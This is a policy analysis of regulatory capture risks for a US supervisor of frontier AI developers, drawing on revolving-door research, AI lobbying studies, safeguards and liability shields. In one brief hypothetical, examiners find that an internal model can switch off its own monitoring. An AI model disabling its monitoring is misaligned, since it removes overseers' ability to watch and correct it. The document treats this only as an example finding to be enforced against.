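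DeHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. To measure toughness, the researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive.

SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won higher damages than their colleagues when a case involved any, but were otherwise no tougher or softer. The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often fought the SEC. When a lawyer's future firm ranked at the 75th percentile for this kind of work instead of the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely. The firms with the most to gain from lenient enforcement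 were apparently hiring the SEC's more aggressive lawyers.

Among lawyers who left for these specialist firms, however, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff.

A more serious problem is that deHaan and colleagues could study only cases the SEC had filed. A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour might persuade the agency not to bring a case, and the SEC does not release data on those decisions. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and found nothing suspicious. In *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, doubts that research of this kind can detect the revolving door's subtler effects.

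### Why the results differ

Both sets of findings could easily be right, because the two jobs differ. A patent examiner rules on applications from the firm that may offer a job, while an SEC lawyer who is tough on one company can impress law firms that had nothing to do with the case. SEC lawsuits are also public and a judge oversees them, whereas patent examiners make many small decisions that hardly anyone reviews.

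The same people may show both effects. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe two studies of credit-rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. The analysts had rated their future employers slightly higher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. But in one of the studies, these analysts were more accurate overall.

Bank examiners are the closest comparison to AI supervisors. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, earlier research on examiners, including work by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), has tended not to find capture. But that research compared different states or periods, so it could miss an examiner who was lenient only toward the one bank that might hire them.

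An AI examiner would have the same conflict of interest as a patent examiner, and probably a larger pay gap. If the agency worked like the Federal Reserve, committees would review important decisions, which should make favours harder to grant. Examiners' wish to show skill could also help, because finding a subtle flaw in a developer's safety test demonstrates an ability that any developer would pay for. But insisting that the company delay a launch because of the flaw demonstrates little more, and annoys the people who hire. Hopes of a job might therefore make examiners better at checking and weaker at acting. The SEC results count somewhat against this guess, because lawyers who left for specialist firms charged chief executives more often, even though doing so also makes enemies.

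### Former colleagues and shared outlooks

A shared outlook is much harder to measure than a job move. A good test would be to assign examiners to firms at random and track how their judgements change over several years, but six or ten AI developers would be too few. The interviews and recordings from the New York Fed are more direct evidence, but they come from a single institution.

One indirect test is whether officials who used to work in the industry are more sympathetic to it. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. This is mildly reassuring for an AI supervisor, which would have to recruit many of its experts from developers. But a trial lawyer's job is adversarial, and an examiner who used to work at OpenAI and now sits in its offices would have a friendlier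 relationship with the company.

Researchers have also studied people who have already left the agency. SEC staff send companies comment letters that question their financial filings, and a company may have to amend its filing in response. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters*, a 2023 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending than companies using other lawyers. If half of the companies using other lawyers amended their filings, about 40% of those using former SEC lawyers would. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently accounted for the result, which the researchers attribute to their familiarity with former colleagues.

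Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but people who left the SEC recently also have the most current knowledge of what it will accept. Better answers and friendlier reviewers would both lead to fewer amendments. A company gets the same advantage either way, so AI developers would have good reason to hire a supervisor's staff even if nobody had ever done them a favour.

Researchers also disagree about which agencies are most at risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the patent findings with other work, including a study in which Randall and Thomas argue that the revolving door may expose the heads of SEC divisions to cultural bias. It concludes that the revolving door can be good or bad depending on the agency. This fits the evidence better than any general rule, but it also means that nobody can infer the likely effect at an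 AI supervisor from studies of patents or securities.

### Facts that only the company has

Officials can come to share the industry's view without wanting a job in it or making friends there. Suppose an official has a week to decide whether a model is safe, and the developer supplies the test results, the definitions of success and the explanation of anything odd. Even a conscientious official will probably reach the developer's conclusion.

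*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, information asymmetry and a high concentration of resources as features that make capture more likely. Frontier AI has all three. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that lawmakers who rely on industry experts may let those experts influence legal definitions so that compliance costs fall on other companies. The institute prefers private governance to regulation, so it has a reason to stress this danger, but the mechanism is plausible.

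The pollution audits in Gujarat are the closest thing to an experiment on this channel. An official who trusted the reports that factories had paid for would have been far too lenient, even while acting in good faith, and better information partly corrected the problem. Whether the original situation counts as capture depends partly on the definition, though factories that deliberately bought false readings would come close to meeting even Carpenter and Moss's strict one.

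### Pressure from above

When a company complains to a politician about an examiner's decision, the examiner may hear only that superiors now want more proof. Tarullo describes examiners who fear their superiors, and such examiners would probably comply.

Some of the better evidence on how expert staff respond to political pressure comes from public health. GAO, the congressional auditor, examined the American response to COVID-19 in 2020 and found that staff at three health agencies had witnessed interference that may have altered public health guidance or delayed scientific findings, according to UPI's *House hearing details new evidence that Trump politically interfered in U.S. COVID-19 response* (2022). They did not report it because they feared retaliation, assumed their leaders already knew or were unsure how.

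This case shows that specialists can stay quiet when they see their work distorted. It is not evidence of regulatory capture, because the congressional committee investigating it accused the administration of putting the 2020 election first, not of serving an industry. But a developer with allies in the White House could benefit from the same silence without ever contacting the specialists.

Rules about whom to supervise can also change with the government. Mehta's example is the process for designating financial companies as systemically important, which American officials tightened in 2023 and proposed to partly loosen again in 2026.

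### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in early 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts said the industry used agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in nine, and the industry's high status and its influence on the media in seven each. The revolving door, which economists have studied most closely, was not among the most common answers.

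Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They were generally more worried about industry influence producing weak rules, or none, than about it producing the kind of strict rules Stigler described, which keep out competitors.

These interviews are a good guide to what informed people worried about in early 2024, but they do not show whether the methods worked. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience and showed them a list of possible mechanisms, which may have influenced their answers. The experts were also discussing how governments write policy rather than supervision, since no American agency was supervising developers. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and it is hard to prove that anyone has turned policy away from the public interest when there is so little agreement on what that interest is.

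Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies gain influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, mostly from around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kind was attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, followed by breaking or stretching existing laws. The most frequent justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

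The figure of 249 is weak evidence of how much capture there is. Researchers chose 25 of the articles because they concerned influence over regulation or public debate, and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the choice of articles greatly affected the results. Some of the 27 categories are also very broad. They include exaggerating what a product can do and ignoring copyright law, which a company can do without capturing a regulator.

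Deciding what counted was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped instances they could not agree on. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes, although they call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list is useful as a guide to what to look for, but the case for an emergency would need evidence of what regulators did as a result of these mechanisms.

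### Known moves and political money

Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent revolving-door cases in the articles they examined: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials still held a stake in a company while in office. The paper also describes Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral.

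People also move into government. The venture capitalists David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan held senior AI posts in the second Trump administration before stepping down earlier in 2026, and Sacks still sits on the president's technology advisory council. None of these moves shows that anyone made a biased decision, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the AI industry would have trouble understanding it.

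Companies' spending on influence is easier to measure than its effects. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. That is 25 times CAISSI's annual budget. Musk has many other interests, so the donation was probably not mainly about AI, but an examiner at xAI would likely still have it in mind.

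### The testing centre and the White House

CAISSI is the closest thing the United States has to a technical regulator for frontier AI, but it has no power to supervise anyone. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* described a weak and unsettled agency. By AP's count, its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

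The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. Administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued to test models and share results inside the government. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

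In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, then told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

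Critics fear that politicians could soften or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. They may be right, since it gained little of either at a distance from the White House. But an agency whose importance depends on the president's attention will find it hard to publish something he dislikes.

The published accounts do not really support calling all this regulatory capture. Hindustan Times describes a struggle within the administration, in which security officials wanted more control over testing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power, and has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A developer might want a stronger centre because it cares about safety, prefers a technical agency to a security one, or expects to get along well with the staff, and outsiders cannot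 easily tell which. Whatever the motive, the industry does not seem to have silenced the centre.

The loss of published reports still makes capture easier. Outside researchers could use the centre's published assessments to notice if it was lenient with a company, but now they mostly have to trust that it is independent.

### Supervision as a weapon

Officials who can quietly favour a company can also use that power to punish one. Suppose two developers submit similar models for testing. The supervisor clears one in ten days and asks the other for three more rounds of tests, which take two months. Each request might look reasonable, and because the files are secret, outsiders could not compare the two cases. A company that merely expected such treatment might stop criticising the government, hire people the president likes or donate to his allies.

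The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a possible example of this. In April the White House forced out the director of the testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher. Hindustan Times reports that some officials thought his removal stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. The White House may have had other reasons, and it could also be legitimate to object to a regulator who had recently worked for a company he would be testing. But if the officials were right, a quarrel with one developer influenced who would test every developer's models.

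The centre had no power to demand anything from Anthropic, so the incident is not an example of supervisory power being used against the company. A supervisor that could read internal messages and delay launches would give a hostile administration many more ways to harm a company, such as leaking an embarrassing document or examining its every minor change while ignoring larger ones elsewhere.

Secrecy is a particular concern where officials treat AI safety as a matter of national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that recent appointments show the administration framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for an attack, but the same secrecy would make it hard to find out whether a delay was about safety or revenge.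 This gives some support for requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic's October draft bill would have done.

Political misuse and capture can also occur together. A president could order the supervisor to be lenient with companies that support him and harsh with one that does not. Addressing only capture, by giving the supervisor more power and fewer reasons to be lenient, could make political misuse worse.

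### When there are only a few firms to watch

Most of these channels are stronger when there are only a few developers. An examiner with only six likely employers in the industry could lose a large part of the job market by offending one of them. Patent examiners had many more potential employers and were still lenient toward firms that merely might have hired them. The supervisor also has fewer companies to consult for a second opinion, though rivals may point out each other's mistakes. The heads of all six companies can also get a meeting with the president, as they showed when they signed the September accord.

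Political misuse is also easier when a rule covers few companies. A rule for AI developers above a certain size might affect only the company the government wants to hurt, whereas it is harder to single out one bank with a rule that applies to thousands.

On the other hand, the public can watch six companies much more easily than thousands. If each had 20 examiners, there would be 120 to track. Journalists could notice if the head of the examination team at Google DeepMind took a job with the company, whereas few people would notice a patent examiner joining a law firm. The press reported the testing centre's change of director, the missing reports and the new reporting line within months, even though the centre is tiny. Rivals, members of Congress and advocacy groups are also watching.

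Researchers can see who changed jobs, who met whom and who gave money, but it is much harder to establish whether any of this changed a decision. Suppose examiners normally clear a company in 60% of their reviews, but in 69% when the company will later hire them, which is about the same difference as in the patent office. A researcher would need roughly 440 reviews of future employers, and another 440 of other companies, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 12 of the 120 examiners left each year to join the company they had supervised, and each had completed ten reviews of it, collecting enough reviews of future employers would take nearly four years. The researcher would also need access to the confidential files.

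## Safeguards against capture and what they cost

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists eight safeguards against capture that an AI supervisor could borrow, mostly from banking. Several would leave the supervisor's staff knowing less about each company or make their jobs harder to fill.

| Safeguard | What it mainly blocks | Main cost with six developers |
|---|---|---|
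| Rotating staff at least every five years | Shared outlook | Lost knowledge of the company |
| Moving work off-site | Shared outlook from daily contact | Fewer informal conversations |
| Several years' cooling-off before joining a supervised firm | Hope of a job | Fewer applicants |
| More horizontal examinations | Dependence on one firm's account | Less time for each firm |
| Overlapping supervisors | Influence over any single agency | Duplicate experts, slower decisions |
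| Outside peer review | Shared outlook, pressure from above | Few qualified outsiders |
| Varied hiring | Shared outlook | Some recruits know less about AI |
| An appointed dissenter | Shared outlook, deference to superiors | Slower decisions |

### Rotation and distance

The OCC moves the examiner in charge of each large bank to a different bank every five years. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review of the OCC's defences against capture, found that the rotation policy covered only managers, about 23% of the staff who supervised large banks. A manager who led the work on one kind of risk could stay for ten years, then switch to another risk at the same bank for ten more. The deputy comptrollers above them, who approve formal enforcement actions, did not have to rotate.

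In 2026 GAO was still urging the FDIC to rotate some of the case managers who oversee its large banks. GAO worries that people who deal with the same bank for years develop close relationships with its management, according to Banking Dive. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that rotation makes examiners stricter. A five-year limit on assignments would also have done little to prevent the capture that a New York Fed employee saw set in "within three weeks."

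Nuclear inspectors are even closer to the firms they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each power plant site and gives them offices there. It has traditionally limited postings to seven years, and it bars inspectors from owning shares in companies that run nuclear plants. These inspectors can compare a physical plant with detailed technical rules, so they probably have less room to be lenient than an AI examiner would.

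If an AI examiner needs a year to learn how a developer works, a five-year limit on each assignment means that about a fifth of the team is learning at any time. A two-year limit would raise that to half. When there are only six developers, rotation also does little to reduce examiners' hopes of being hired by one, because it only moves them from one likely employer to another.

Moving examiners off-site reduces daily contact with the company's staff. In 2013, international reviewers hired by the OCC recommended this where practical, partly because examiners might become too familiar with a bank's middle managers. The OCC started to move its teams but reversed the plan in 2017 because its head considered the move impractical. AI examiners could work mostly from a government building and visit a secure room at the developer to read its most sensitive files. They would miss some useful gossip,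 and neither bank regulators' experience nor research shows how much independence they would gain.

### Cooling-off when there are six employers

Under federal law, a senior examiner who has led the supervision of a large bank may not take a paid job there for one year after leaving the agency. Less senior examiners can join the bank immediately. Between 2015 and 2017, 86 OCC employees told the agency they were leaving for a bank or a related company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank's officials.

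When an OCC examiner joins a bank they recently examined, a colleague who works on another bank is supposed to check the examiner's past decisions for favouritism. The OCC did 16 of these reviews over three years, and one led to a referral to the Treasury's inspector general. GAO found three other cases in which the agency had skipped the review, although the employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year. Sixteen reviews are too few to show how common favouritism is. Still, this safeguard has little downside, because it does not stop anyone from taking a job.

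A long ban would cost AI examiners much more. Suppose an examiner earns $200,000 and could earn $600,000 at a developer. A three-year ban covering all six developers would cost her up to $1.2 million in lost pay, and her skills might be out of date by the end. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract people who would not come for a government salary. They may attract some, but probably not enough to staff a large agency if examiners face a long ban.

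A one-year ban on joining only the company she supervised would be a much smaller burden on her, since the other five could hire her immediately. It would also address the problem seen among patent examiners, who favoured the firms that later hired them. She could still try to win over a developer she had never examined, but she would have fewer favours to offer it.

### What alternating examiners revealed

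*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on overlapping supervisors. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank is in trouble. The researchers could therefore compare how each treated the same bank.

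Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners were more likely to raise ratings, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap was largest in the grade for management, which depends most on an examiner's judgement. States with more lenient examiners also had higher rates of bank failure, and a bank was more likely to fail later if its state examiners had been much more lenient than its federal ones. A weak local economy could explain part of this, because it can cause both leniency and failures.

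These results are not good evidence of capture by banks. Agarwal and colleagues named capture by industry as a partial explanation in the 2012 version of their paper, but in the 2013 version they found no support for corruption, including the revolving door. State examiners seemed lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy, and also because they had less money and expertise. State regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks.

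Before the 1994 law, federal and state agencies both supervised these banks in every period. When the agencies began taking turns, supervision became significantly more lenient. Banks also seemed to tidy up their accounts as a federal examination approached. Two agencies supervising an AI developer should therefore do so at the same time, preferably on a schedule the developer can't predict.

Overlap between regulators can also slow decisions. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites the 2008 collapse of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation found that poor coordination between the bank's two regulators had made matters worse.

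The EU's AI Office already provides some overlapping oversight of American AI developers, and New York's new office will soon add more, so Congress would not need to create a second federal agency. EU oversight might be particularly useful when American officials are worried about jobs or share prices, as the state examiners were about local unemployment. But a federal law should specify which agency acts first in an emergency.

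### Comparison, outside review and dissent

Horizontal examinations are better for spotting an unusual developer than for judging whether a team is lenient. If six equally strict teams each issued an average of ten findings a year, with the number varying by chance, at least one team would issue five or fewer in about a third of years. A team might also issue few findings because its company is safer. Headquarters should look more closely at a team with a low count, but the count cannot show that the team has been captured.

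Outside reviewers can question habits that the whole agency shares. In 2013, reviewers asked why the OCC's vision statement included helping national banks to compete, and the agency removed that goal. This was a modest success, but the reversal on off-site work shows that changes made on reviewers' advice may not last. For AI, staff from the British institute would be well qualified, if the United States were willing to share its developers' secrets with them.

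Hiring people from varied backgrounds is the only one of the eight safeguards that should make recruitment easier. An agency could hire accident investigators, auditors and former nuclear inspectors to examine how a developer manages risk, and save its scarce AI researchers for testing models. Beim recommended that the New York Fed do something similar, though there is little evidence that varied hiring changes decisions. SEC lawyers who came from private law firms, for instance, were no more lenient than their colleagues.

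An appointed dissenter has the job of arguing against the team's conclusion. At the FDIC, examiners from two banks told GAO they were worried about managers who changed conclusions without consulting them or did not welcome other views. OCC examiners can appeal to an ombudsman, but not anonymously. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome. They would also count how many decisions change after a challenge. If almost none do, the dissenter has probably become a formality.

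### Rules that leave less to discretion

None of Wills's eight safeguards forces a supervisor to act. A legislature could add rules that make it harder for a supervisor to drop or delay a finding without anyone noticing.

One safeguard is to require written reasons when a proposed finding is dropped. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at the files of three examinations by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In two of them, examiners had proposed formal findings that never reached the bank, and the files did not explain who had dropped them or why. OCC policy required staff to delete earlier drafts. In one case the final letter was the ninth version, and the first eight were gone. The decisions to drop the findings may have been right, but later reviewers could not check them.

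The OCC objected that keeping fuller records would take time away from examinations, but by 2022 it had begun to require examiners to record why a proposed finding did not reach the bank. According to GAO, the OCC has carried out seven of GAO's nine recommendations. The OCC still does not systematically track informal advice to banks, or have a policy of checking for conflicts of interest when it assigns staff.

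Supervisors should also explain why they close a finding. regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture' related to documentation* (2020) describes how FDIC managers sometimes did not clearly record how they had concluded that a bank had fixed a problem. If six AI teams each closed 20 findings a year and spent half a day explaining each one, the explanations would take 60 working days, or about a quarter of one person's year.

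Automatic deadlines limit delay by sending any problem a developer has not fixed by a set date to a senior official, who must act or sign a written explanation for not acting. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had no such deadline and left their planned memorandum in draft for months. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such deadlines to the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, which people design in calm periods so that nobody has to decide during a panic.

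Examiners could avoid triggering an automatic deadline by giving informal advice instead of issuing a finding. The OCC forbids its staff to use informal advice as a first step towards a finding, but it cannot be sure they comply without tracking that advice. Some bankers also have an incentive to prefer informal advice, because they earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings. An AI agency with automatic deadlines would therefore have to log informal advice too.

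Publishing findings after a delay would let outsiders compare the supervisor's decisions with what happened later. AI developers have no depositors who might panic at the news, but publication could expose their trade secrets and security flaws. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of each important decision and withholding details only for a stated reason and period.

Congress could also set the supervisor's fees by law. GAO (2019) warns that an agency funded by banks' fees may feel pressure to attract and keep those banks, since American banks can change supervisors by changing their charters. AI developers could not switch supervisors in this way if the law assigned them all to one federal agency and fixed what they paid, but they could still lobby Congress to lower the fee.

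### A supervisor for six developers

The earlier estimate for six full teams with support staff was 240 people and $72 million a year. Here is one way to divide the same 240 people so that the agency depends less on any one team:

| Group | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Six company teams of 12 | 72 | Follow one developer each |
| Shared specialists | 120 | Test models and compare all six developers |
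| Review office | 30 | Challenge decisions and recheck closed findings |
| Handover posts | 18 | Let new team members overlap with the people they replace |

Team members stay with a company for three years, so each team replaces four people a year and the agency replaces 24. The 18 handover posts let each newcomer work alongside the person leaving for nine months. Most departing members join the shared specialists, so the agency keeps some of their knowledge. The teams work mainly from a government building and spend about two days a week at the developer.

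Anyone leaving a company team must wait a year before joining the developer they supervised, and the agency pays their salary during that year. Paying six people a year $200,000 each would cost $1.2 million, raising the total budget to $73.2 million. Each developer pays a fixed fee of $12.2 million. The shared specialists work on all six developers, so a similar ban would shut them out of the whole industry. Instead, the agency reviews their past work when they leave.

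After a serious finding, the developer has 30 days to fix the problem. If it fails, the head of the agency has ten more days to order a remedy or sign a written explanation for not ordering one. For example, if examiners report on March 1 that an internal model can switch off its own monitoring, and the developer doesn't fix this in time, the head must decide by April 10. If the harm would be irreversible, as with an imminent theft of the model's weights, the agency can order an immediate stop.

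The review office supplies the dissenter for each important decision and rechecks a random fifth of closed findings. A year after each decision, the agency publishes a summary that names the official responsible. Outside reviewers examine the whole agency every three years.

These safeguards make supervision less deep. Company teams have 12 members instead of 20, and the best examiner at a developer has to leave just as she has come to know it well. She is also allowed to join a rival developer immediately, because a wider ban would discourage too many applicants. Developers will sometimes rush a repair to meet the 30-day deadline, and their engineers may write less down because of the published summaries.

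The design gives the least protection against political pressure. A president could replace the agency's head with someone who signs a weak excuse for every overdue finding, and the public would not see the first one for a year. Sending each excuse to the relevant committees of Congress on the day it is signed would shorten the wait, but more people could then leak a developer's secrets.

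## Supervision as a shield for the supervised firm

Even an honest and independent supervisor can be useful to the company it watches. After an accident, the company can tell a court that officials had checked its work, which can affect who pays for the harm. It can also tell customers and investors the same thing long before any accident, to gain their trust.

### Four kinds of legal protection

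In most American states, a company that is sued can offer its compliance with safety rules as evidence that it was careful, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. Under a regulatory compliance defence, complying with the rules is enough to defeat the lawsuit. Michigan, for example, used to shield drug makers from most lawsuits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, unless the company had bribed officials or withheld information from them. Legislators repealed the rule in 2023.

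Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law, on which most American injury lawsuits rest. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after a detailed review, and federal device law barred states from adding requirements. The Supreme Court ruled that a verdict against Medtronic would amount to such a requirement, so the lawsuit failed.

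In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a similar lawsuit. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the law on prescription drugs had no clause like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission. The Court also observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their products than the agency did. An AI supervisor would have far fewer products to monitor, but it would also know less about them than their developers did.

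A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal penalties or claims if it takes specified steps. The company can plan more easily because it knows in advance what it has to do, but it has less reason to do more.

The bank examination privilege allows a bank regulator to withhold its examiners' opinions and recommendations from people suing a bank, so that examiners and bankers can speak frankly. The privilege belongs to the regulator, not the bank. It does not cover purely factual information, and a judge can override it if the plaintiffs' need is strong enough. Congress could give an AI supervisor a similar privilege.

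### An incident that an examiner had reviewed

Suppose a developer sells an agent that manages computer networks. Before the launch, a government examiner reads the safety tests, asks two questions and raises no objection. Six months later the agent mistakenly shuts down a hospital's network and patients are hurt. The hospital and the patients sue for $200 million, arguing that the developer should have made a human approve every shutdown.

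In California the developer could not reply that the agent had acted on its own. A state law in force since January 2026 rules out that defence, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained when it considered the bill. The value of the examiner's review would depend on which rule applied:

| Rule | What the review does for the developer | How the hospital could still win |
|---|---|---|
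| Compliance is evidence | The jury may count it in the developer's favour | Show that a careful company would have required approval |
| Presumption of care | The court starts by assuming the developer was careful | Bring evidence that it was not |
| Safe harbour | It defeats the claim | Prove an exception, such as intentional misconduct |
| Preemption | The judge may dismiss the case at the start | Show that the developer broke the federal rules |

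If the review counts only as evidence, the hospital will want to see the examiner's notes. They might show that the examiner had two days for the whole file, or never saw the most important test. If the agency had a privilege like the one in banking, it could refuse to hand them over. The notes might also embarrass the agency, which would have to defend its own judgement once a product it did not object to had hurt people. A developer that wants the jury to hear about the review should therefore have to accept that the judge may read the notes.

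The hospital could still demand the developer's logs, because the privilege does not cover facts. But if preemption ended the case early, the hospital might never see the logs, and the public would lose a source of information independent of the supervisor.

Legal protection can also discourage the developer from preventing the accident. Suppose human approval costs $10 million to build and cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 2%. If the developer would have to pay for any accident, building the control saves it an expected 8% of $200 million, or $16 million, so it builds it. If legal protection means it would pay in only a quarter of cases, the expected saving falls to $4 million, and it leaves the control out. The developer is then $6 million better off on average than if it had built the control, and the hospital is five times as likely to suffer an accident.

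If the examiner had insisted on human approval, the shield would not have made the accident more likely, but it would still have moved most of the cost of the remaining 2% risk from the developer to the hospital and its patients.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

An early version of California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, certification would have defeated any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that this March 2025 version would have protected careless users of the product as well as its developer. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road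 anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

The committee's staff also worried that businesses using certified products would avoid looking for dangers, because a business that knew of a danger might appear to have caused any resulting harm intentionally. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill. They argued that it would encourage developers to meet demanding standards, and that legal clarity would help people adopt AI with confidence. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, partly because they thought the industry would have too little say in the standards.

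The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already give a company credit for following good standards, so a special defence matters most when the standards are bad. This seems to be the best argument against the shield.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. Legislators later dropped the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The law the governor signed on September 9, 2026 makes audits voluntary. In a lawsuit, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

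That is close to the ordinary rule in most states. Oddly, the wording mentions only that an audit took place, not what the auditor found, though a jury would presumably want to hear both. Developers may have to wait even for this small benefit, because the state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for the auditors.

### Europe and Congress

A developer that follows the EU's code of practice gets some protection against penalties from the European Commission but very little against lawsuits from people its products injure. It can rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act until official technical standards exist, and the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Neither rule stops an injured person from suing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, treats software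 as a product and helps injured people obtain evidence from the manufacturer.

The European rules could also protect developers in the United States. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would treat a developer as meeting some of the state's requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This would spare developers duplicate paperwork. Whether it protected the public would depend on the agreement, and the ones CAISI has signed so far are voluntary.

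The federal proposals of 2026 differ widely on lawsuits. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would let people sue developers for negligence, defective products and broken warranties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks, along with a ban on states enforcing their own laws against some of those risks (CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). If victims could not sue under the new duty, they might have less protection than before.

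The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (quoted in Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, neither will protect anyone in the meantime.

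Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws but keep "state common law on liability", the rules judges have developed for injury cases. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said this in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also mentioned, as a precedent for preemption, the federal rules for high-risk medical devices, which defeated the lawsuit against Medtronic. Any bill that bars state "requirements" should therefore protect lawsuits explicitly, or a court might treat a jury's verdict as a requirement.

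The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise civil penalties and "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would not compensate a hospital that was harmed. A floor should leave state lawsuits in place, as long as it preserves the states' judge-made law as well as their statutes.

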